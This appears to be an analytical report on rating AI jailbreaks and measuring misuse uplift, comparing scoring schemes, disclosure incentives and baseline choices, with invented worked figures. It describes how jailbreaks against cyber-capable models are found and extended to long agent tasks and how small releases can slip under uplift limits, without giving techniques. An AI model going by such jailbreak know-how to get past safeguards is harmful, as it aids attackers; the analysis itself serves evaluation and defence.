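Here N is the number of attackers who obtain the jailbreak, w is the share who can make it work, b is the number of attacks each of them attempts, and g is the extra harm per attempt compared with their other tools. These correspond loosely to discoverability, ease of weaponization, breadth and capability gain. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

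log H = log N + log w + log b + log g

Adding the four scores is therefore sound if every point, on every axis, multiplies the harm by the same factor. This fits Anthropic's description of its levels as logarithmic "in spirit". If that factor is 3 in the invented case, the March leak multiplies the harm by 3⁴, or 81, and the free model that appears in June divides it by 3², or 9. The jailbreak then does nine times as much extra harm in June as in January, so June's higher total is correct.

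As in the earlier web server example, the harm could also fall if the jailbreak reached fewer people. But a public jailbreak gets the same discoverability score whether the number of attackers using it grows fivefold or a hundredfold, so a rater who has an estimate of the number of users should report that estimate next to the score.

Stopping at zero also makes sense mathematically, because if g is zero, the product is zero however many people have the jailbreak. But gains just above zero are hard to rate. At a factor of 3 per point, a capability gain of 1 is only 27 times smaller than a gain of 4. A gain a thousand times smaller than the maximum does not fit on the scale, so the rater has to choose between a 1, which is far too high, and a 0, which ends the scoring. This is why the rating in the invented case falls so abruptly in September.

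Raters can also count the same fact twice. If a public tool makes a jailbreak both available and easy to use, raters can correctly give it points for both, provided they first ask how many people can get the tool and then how many of those people can make it work. They double-count if they raise the score for ease merely because the jailbreak is famous.

Severity of harm is harder to rate because it has no separate axis. A jailbreak that helps someone deface websites may offer the same advance over existing tools as one that helps someone shut down a power grid. The description of the top capability score does mention severe consequences, and reviewers can raise the final level. A rater should at least write down the worst plausible result so that reviewers know when to raise it.

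### Three other ways to rate a jailbreak

The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, has since released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework until then. The framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four axes much like Anthropic's. Capability gain and capability scope make up severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood.

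The Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. A ceiling would address the June problem in the invented case, because publicity could no longer raise a jailbreak with little capability gain into a high band. But the ceiling could also make the rating too low for a dangerous jailbreak, since a small gain for 10,000 people may do more harm than a large gain for ten.

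Under this framework, a capability gain of 0 means that the jailbroken model helps attackers no more than other models or tools do. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a model that will help flood a website with traffic, a service attackers can already buy. The Forum stresses that such a finding still needs attention through ordinary security practices. A 3 means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. Because the two scores use different comparisons, a weak model that loses all its safeguards may seem to fit both. It performs as well as it ever could, but attackers may already have better tools, so raters should check for a 0 first.

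CNAS proposed four axes of its own while Fable 5 was still offline. They cover all kinds of dangerous requests, whereas the other two scales cover only cyberattacks.

| What the rater judges | CJS draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works for | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
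| Whether it lasts through long tasks | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Part of diffusion |
| How easily attackers can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |

The most useful addition is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one question and answer, a longer conversation, or an agent that acts on its own for hours. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute broke Fable 5's safeguards for single exchanges within hours and extended the jailbreak to long agent tasks within days. A single answer might explain one step of an attack, while an agent could carry out many, so a rater who tested only single exchanges on the first day would have missed most of the danger.

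On the "unlocks" axis, CNAS puts mild content and content that is already available at the same low end. This helps with setting priorities, but the rating doesn't distinguish a harmless answer from a dangerous one that anybody can find. The dangerous answer can become important again if the other source disappears. CNAS also gives no points and no rule for combining the axes. This avoids the problems of adding scores, but two officials could agree on all four axes and still disagree about what to do.

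0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, uses its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework to sort hundreds of submissions a month. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score depends on how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, how easily a user can redirect it to other subjects, and the quality of what the model then produces. 0DIN calls the first of these the blast radius, and considers a technique that works on ten models fundamentally more dangerous than one that works on a single model.

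The CJS draft could lead a rater to the opposite conclusion. Suppose one jailbreak works on ten equally capable models from ten developers. Each developer could argue that the other nine models already offer the same help, so the capability gain from its own model is zero. All ten developers would then rate the jailbreak CJS-0, even though it works on every one of their models. To prevent this, raters should exclude from the baseline any model that helps only because of the same jailbreak, and score the technique once for all the models it affects.

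### Who should decide

Anthropic had a commercial reason to rate Amazon's finding low. The Commerce Department was not neutral either, because it had issued the order and its own testing centre then examined the safeguards. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded from the episode that the US government has no set process for approving frontier models.

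Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that a scale owned by AI developers would have the same credibility problem as a vulnerability score kept by the software's vendor. It favors an independent security body such as OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Its author discloses that he is a founding member of that project, so he also has a stake in who owns the scale. Moving the scale to the Frontier Model Forum would not solve the credibility problem, because the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kumari, *Explained*).

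CNAS proposes that the government rate jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on models from across the industry and then rate it. Testing the variants would show whether the technique could do more than the original report described, which Anthropic's comparison left uncertain. The agencies would also match the response to the risk, from a simple repair to limiting access to verified users or, for the most serious risks, shutting down public access. But an intelligence agency may want to keep a useful jailbreak secret, and outsiders would have little chance to check its ratings.

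It may work better to split the task between the developer and an outside rater. The developer knows best how its filters work and how quickly it can repair them, so it can supply the evidence for ease of weaponization. The outside rater should decide capability gain, because that score can end the rating and the developer has the greatest stake in it. That rater needs access to the model, the reported answers and a set of comparison models, but does not need to own the scale.

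Whoever decides on the rating has to work quickly. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. A full comparison with other models may take longer. The developer could first assume a high capability gain and limit the affected function, then let the outside rater revise the score once the tests are complete. The draft's ban on lowering a level would have to exempt these emergency ratings, or developers would be reluctant to issue them.

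### Problems with disclosure

A new jailbreak has to be reported before it can be rated, and researchers do not always have somewhere to report it. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. El lado del mal points out that OpenAI's bounty programme for ChatGPT still excluded jailbreaks in July 2026. A researcher who finds a technique that works on both companies' models may therefore have a clear way to report it to only one of them.

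Attackers benefit from that kind of gap because, as *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) warns, they can try another model when one refuses a request. If only one developer receives a report, the others cannot repair the same weakness, but sending it to all of them makes a leak more likely because more people know the technique.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that the stakes rise with every model release, and says that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. It also mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI had searched that model for universal jailbreaks and found none. One of the article's authors did this kind of research, so it gives the perspective of people who report jailbreaks rather than those who receive the reports. The Sol case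 still shows why a developer should not dismiss a new report just because an earlier test found nothing.

A jailbreak scores zero on the discoverability axis while its report is confidential and gets the full score once it is public. A developer that is slow to act therefore benefits from the reporter's silence, and a frustrated reporter can raise the rating by publishing. Schneier described the same conflict over software flaws in 2001. The rater could weaken these incentives by treating every confidential jailbreak as public after, say, 30 days, unless the developer has blocked it.

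Secrecy also makes a rating impossible to check. In the Fable 5 case, the public had to choose between believing a government that relied on an unnamed partner and believing a company defending its own product. A published rating can leave out the jailbreak itself and still give the date, the four scores, the tasks the model completed and which comparison models could do the same. CNAS distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a ready-made prompt. Raters should record which is public, because a description of a technique may still require skilled work before it produces anything.

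### Whether raters would agree

Two analysts who score the same software flaw with CVSS can reach different results, for example because they assume different settings on the affected machine. This can happen even though they are scoring a fixed version of the software. Someone who rates a jailbreak has to judge a model whose filters may change during the week, and also decide what all the other available tools can do. Raters are therefore unlikely to agree more often about jailbreaks than about software flaws.

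If two raters give the same score on each axis 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will match on all four axes only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Some of these differences won't affect the final level, since totals of 9 and 10 may fall in the same band. But the bands don't resolve the disagreement when one rater scores capability gain as 0 and the other scores it as 1. For the jailbreak in the June row of the invented case, the first rater would report a CJS-0 and the second a total of 10.

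Anthropic published the draft with worked examples but no results from independent raters. A trial would need fairly few resources. Ten people could each score the same 30 past jailbreaks, using the same dated list of available tools and without knowing which company's model was involved. The organisers should report how often the raters choose the same level and, separately, how often they disagree about whether the capability gain is zero. If most of the disagreement is about zero, adding examples near that boundary would help more than refining the definitions of the other axes. A second round without the list of tools would show how much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what attackers already have.

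Consistent ratings could still be a poor guide to action. Resilient Cyber cites research showing that choosing which software flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that CISA has replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision procedure called SSVC. The newsletter's main complaint is that severity scores leave out the setting. A jailbroken customer service chatbot may only embarrass its owner, while the same jailbreak could let an attacker damage a company whose AI agent controls its production systems. The model's developer can't rate those two cases for its customers, so each organisation that uses the model has to factor in what its own copy can access and do.

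## How the choice of cut-off changes the measured risk

Suppose a given type of attacker succeeds at a task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 45% with today's tools and AI models, and 50% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 40 percentage points compared with 2021 but 5 points compared with today, because today's tools and models already supply the other 35. A developer that has promised stronger safeguards for any model that adds at least 10 points would therefore have to apply them if the cut-off is 2021, but not if it is today.

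Both figures are correct. However, evaluators can't measure them equally well, and they suit different decisions.

### When 5 points cannot be told from zero

Imagine a trial in which 200 people use the new model and 200 use today's tools, and that 100 succeed in one group and 90 in the other. If p₁ is the success rate with the model, p₀ is the rate without it and n is the number of people in each group, the usual approximate 95% interval for the true difference is

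(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n)

The interval runs from −4.8 to 14.8 points. The trial therefore can't rule out that the model adds nothing, and it can't rule out that the model exceeds the 10-point limit. Larger groups narrow the interval slowly:

| People in each group | Interval for 50% against 45% | Interval for 50% against 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −14.6 to 24.6 points | 23.8 to 56.2 points |
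| 200 | −4.8 to 14.8 points | 31.9 to 48.1 points |
| 800 | 0.1 to 9.9 points | 36.0 to 44.0 points |

Even with 800 people in each group, a 5-point difference is only just distinguishable from zero, and that assumes the observed rates match the true ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference, evaluators need about 1,560 people in each group, compared with about 20 for a 40-point difference.

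The last column is partly speculative because experts have to estimate the 10%. But a rough estimate may be enough. If the experts' answers range from 5% to 25%, the uplift since 2021 is between 25 and 45 points, which is well above the limit. Their disagreement would matter if the limit were 30 points, which falls within that range.

Evaluators who compare two models working alone can make many more attempts, since runs are cheaper than people. But 1,600 runs on only ten tasks show precisely how the models compare on those tasks and reveal much less about how they compare on others.

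### Five releases that each add 8 points

Attackers can also go from 10% to 50% in small steps. Here each of five releases adds 8 points:

| Release | Attackers' success rate | Added since the previous release | Added since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8 points | 8 points |
| 2 | 26% | 8 points | 16 points |
| 3 | 34% | 8 points | 24 points |
| 4 | 42% | 8 points | 32 points |
| 5 | 50% | 8 points | 40 points |

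No release reaches the 10-point limit against its predecessor, although together they add 40 points. (Today's baseline of 45% is slightly above the fourth release because other companies' tools have improved too.)

Statistical uncertainty makes this worse. If evaluators tested every release against its predecessor with 200 people in each group and observed these rates, only the first release's gain would be distinguishable from zero. An evaluator who treated every inconclusive result as zero would record a total uplift of 8 points.

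The developer also chooses how many releases to make, so it can split a 16-point gain into two releases that each stay under the limit. Frequent small updates have the same effect, even if the developer doesn't intend to avoid the limit.

OpenAI makes a similar comparison when it decides which models to test. The Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model that was below the High level, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. A chain of modest updates might therefore escape attention. But the framework also covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and the biological threshold stays at 2021. OpenAI can catch the chain if it compares each update with the threshold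 as well as with its parent model.

Evaluators can prevent this accumulation by setting a second limit on the total increase since a fixed date. With a 20-point limit, the third release would trigger a review. They could instead compare each model with the last one that had a full evaluation. However, if every full evaluation resets the comparison, this method controls how often they run full evaluations but doesn't limit how high the risk can go.

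### Whether a release should answer only for what it adds

The developer of the fifth release can reasonably object to the 40-point figure, because attackers will still succeed 45% of the time if it withholds the model. Using the 40-point figure would hold the developer responsible for its competitors' models and for ordinary hacking tools, and could deny defenders a useful model over a difference of 5 points.

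This objection is strong if other companies made the first four releases. But if one company made all five, it created most of the baseline that makes the fifth look harmless.

The objection also leaves out the effect on later releases. Once the new model is available, the next developer's baseline is 50%. If that developer accepts a risk that it would have refused at 45%, the fifth release's effect was larger than the 5 points it added. Nobody can measure this effect well, but that is no reason to assume it is zero.

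The right figure depends on the decision:

| Decision | Useful figure | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release one model while the others stay available | Uplift over today's tools and models | 5 points |
| Which safeguards all developers should apply to a capability | Uplift over a fixed year | 40 points |
| Whether one developer's releases have together raised the danger | The sum of that developer's additions | 40 points, if it made all five |
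| How well a hospital should defend its network | The attackers' success rate | 50% |

The hospital needs no uplift figure, because its staff have to stop the attack wherever the attacker's ability came from.

### Clauses on rivals' releases

Some developers' policies let them change their safeguards in response to a competitor's behaviour. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a system exists and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information showing that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

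OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected system raises the baseline risk and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. In the invented case, if an unprotected rival model accounts for most of today's 45% success rate, even perfect safeguards on the new model would lower the success rate by only 5 percentage points. They might also block many harmless requests.

However, the conditions are loose because they don't define "meaningfully" with a number. The trial with 200 people in each group could not distinguish a 5-point increase from no increase, so a developer could truthfully report that it found no significant increase. Equivalence testing would make the condition stricter, but it would require about 765 people in each group if the limit were 10 points and the trial again found a 5-point difference.

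The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also doesn't set a fixed minimum. If breaking OpenAI's safeguards takes an expert 40 hours and breaking the rival's takes 2, OpenAI could weaken its own until they take 3 hours to break and still meet the requirement. If the rival's safeguards then weakened to an hour, OpenAI could weaken its own further. The condition on overall risk might prevent this, but each relaxation raises the baseline risk against which the next is judged. The clause has no provision for restoring the safeguards if the rival repairs or withdraws its model.

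Other companies' models can influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. The internal group that advises OpenAI's leadership considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. That part of the framework does not specify whether a higher baseline justifies weaker safeguards or repeat the duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether a rival's release affected an ordinary decision.

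The clause appears to remain in force, although OpenAI is rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports OpenAI's view that the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it designated Astra under the existing version and does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

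Anthropic has changed its approach more fundamentally. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". That commitment did not depend on what other companies did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the later rewrite, points out that earlier versions did warn that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

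Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not unconditionally commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

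The argument is partly persuasive because, in the invented figures, one developer controls only the last 5 points, while most of the other 35 depend on what everyone else has released. But it also relies on the assumption that the good a careful developer does by continuing to compete outweighs the risk it adds. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that assumption, and an uplift trial can't test it.

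The two policies respond to competitors in opposite directions. OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival is careless, while Anthropic starts from its company plan and commits to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Regardless of what competitors do, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards for models that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) also clarified in April that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

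Anthropic's policy also commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses both overall and marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Readers can then see whether the overall risk is large even when the marginal risk is small.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve companies' policies and warns that measuring risk relative to competitors "could enable collective weakening of standards over time". It recommends that each company state the maximum risk it will accept, partly because outsiders can then see when a standard has weakened. Every company scored below 25% on defining such a maximum. The review covers written commitments, not what companies do in practice, and predates Anthropic's rewrite.

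These clauses may also affect legal liability. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though the law doesn't clearly define a violation. A developer whose framework allows it to relax safeguards could argue that relaxing them complies with the framework.

### A risk model that starts from negligible AI use

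A success rate leaves out how many people attack, how often they try and how much damage they do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, include all of these in models of nine types of cyberattack. In simplified form, each model calculates

expected damage per year = N × f × p × D

where N is the number of attackers, f is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and D is the damage from each success. To estimate p, the researchers divide an attack into steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and estimate the chance of completing each one.

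The researchers first estimate the four factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, based on reports about real attackers, past cases and expert review. They then estimate how the factors change as AI models score higher on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one type of attack, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers had language models play the part of experts. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from its range of estimates, which gives a range for the total damage.

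The best AI systems at the time of the study increased the expected damage in seven of the nine risk models. The expected damage was much higher still with a hypothetical AI that could reliably complete every task in both sets. All four factors contributed to the increases across the nine models. AI did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse.

A small example shows what happens when the baseline changes. It uses the three success rates from before and assumes that attackers without AI do as well as attackers did with the tools of 2021. All the numbers are invented:

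| | No AI | Today's tools and models | The new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 160 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Success rate | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $5 million | $81 million | $120 million |

The new model multiplies the expected damage by 24 compared with no AI, and by about 1.5 compared with today's tools, which is an increase of $39 million a year. An evaluator who measured only the success rate would have found $9 million of that increase, because most of the rest comes from attackers making more attempts. A later cut-off therefore makes the uplift look smaller, but the model's addition is not negligible here, even though the 5-point difference might suggest that it is.

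The number of attempts is also hard to estimate. The experts in the Delphi study disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities. Their disagreement grew with the difficulty of the tasks the AI could complete. The language models' estimates of total risk were lower and less uncertain than the experts'.

Errors also multiply. If all four factors are 50% too high, the expected damage is about five times too high (1.5⁴). But some errors cancel in a ratio. If the true damage per success is twice as high in every column, the new model adds $78 million a year over today's tools instead of $39 million, but the ratio is still about 1.5. Comparing a risk model's results with each other is therefore safer than quoting a dollar figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

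Their estimates can partly provide a later baseline, because they cover the damage both with the AI available at the time and with an AI that completes every task. The difference between the two shows what further progress would add for attackers who already use AI. This method stops working once models complete nearly all the tasks. Frontier models already do so on Cybench, so two very different new models could get the same score there and look equally dangerous.

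### Frozen and current test sets

When evaluators drop common techniques from a test, they move the cut-off forward, and the new scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

Suppose a test in 2025 has 100 tasks, of which 60 use common techniques and 40 use uncommon ones. Model A completes 54 of the common tasks and 8 of the uncommon ones, so it scores 62%. A year later, the evaluators keep the 40 uncommon tasks and replace the other 60 with tasks that use newly published techniques. Model B completes 20 of the 40 uncommon tasks and 6 of the 60 new ones, so it scores 26%.

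Anyone who puts the two scores on one chart will conclude that models have become less capable. If the evaluators keep the old test as a frozen set and run both models on both versions, the results look different:

| | Model A, 2025 | Model B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen set: the 100 tasks from 2025 | 62% | 80% |
| Current set: 40 tasks kept, 60 new | 9% | 26% |

Model B does better on both sets. The frozen set shows how much models have improved since 2025, while the current set shows what they can do with techniques that attackers do not yet commonly use. If Model A is no longer available, evaluators can still compare the models on the 40 tasks in both versions, where the success rate rose from 20% to 50%. Statisticians do something similar when they change the basket of goods in a price index, using a period for which they have prices for both baskets.

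Evaluators who remove tasks because models have mastered them, rather than because attackers can already do them without the model, discard the best evidence of uplift. Scores will then stay low however capable the models become.

A frozen set becomes less useful as scores approach 100% or the answers leak into training data. To measure uplift with either set, evaluators also need a baseline group for that set.

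### What readers need to recompute the result

Readers who disagree with an evaluator's cut-off should be able to apply their own. The best starting point for such reporting is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers tests that use sets of chemical and biological questions, but McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly straightforward to extend to cybersecurity. The standard covers how clearly developers report an evaluation, not the quality of the evaluation itself.

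STREAM's checklist has six parts: the threat, how the evaluators built and scored the test, how they drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the baseline, and the interpretation. Several items help readers recompute a result. Developers should give the exact model version, the number of runs and the uncertainty. For a human baseline, they should also describe the participants, how the evaluators recruited them and how well they did. If there was no human baseline, developers should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

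Under the checklist, evaluators also state which findings would show that their conclusions were wrong, and whether they registered these conditions in advance. They could register the cut-off at the same time, which would stop a developer from choosing whichever date gives the most convenient figure. McCaslin and colleagues describe a related problem in ordinary product comparisons, where companies have used competitors' outdated scores to make their own models look better. In a safety evaluation, a developer would instead be tempted to use a more recent baseline, because it makes a model look less dangerous.

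However, the checklist has no item for the date of the techniques in a test or for their maturity. A report could satisfy every item and still leave readers unable to tell whether a technique was new or routine when the evaluators tested it. For cut-off questions, these entries would fill the gap:

| Entry | On STREAM's checklist? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and active safeguards | Yes | Version tested on 1 October 2026, without refusals |
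| People and successes in each group | Largely | 100 of 200 with the model, 90 of 200 without |
| Tools available to the baseline group, with a date | No specific item | Web search and three named AI models, as of 1 October 2026 |
| Maturity of each technique, with a date and evidence | No | In use by several unrelated groups, checked on 20 September 2026 |
| Techniques dropped since the last test, with reasons | No | 60 tasks moved to the frozen set; free tools complete them |
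| Results for each technique | No specific item | 20 of 40 older tasks, 6 of 60 new ones |
| The limit, and the version of the policy that sets it | Partly | 10 points, under version 2 |

The policy version matters because developers change their thresholds. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February and July 2026. In May, the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which now compares a model with what a team could do without it, for example with "the best AI models as of 2023". An April finding that a model was below the threshold is therefore not directly comparable with one from June.

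Some entries could help attackers, particularly results for techniques not yet public. STREAM's general advice is to give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and to publish a statement from that body in the report. The public version could still include the date and maturity of each technique without describing how it works.

With these entries, a reader can update the result without repeating the trial. Suppose the evaluators also tested a group that had only conventional tools, and 60 of its 200 members succeeded. A month later, a developer withdraws the best of the three AI models that the baseline group used. The baseline success rate is now probably between 30%, the rate without AI, and the earlier 45%. The new model's uplift is therefore between 5 and 20 points, before allowing for sampling error. The evaluators need a new baseline group to find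 out whether the uplift exceeds the 10-point limit.
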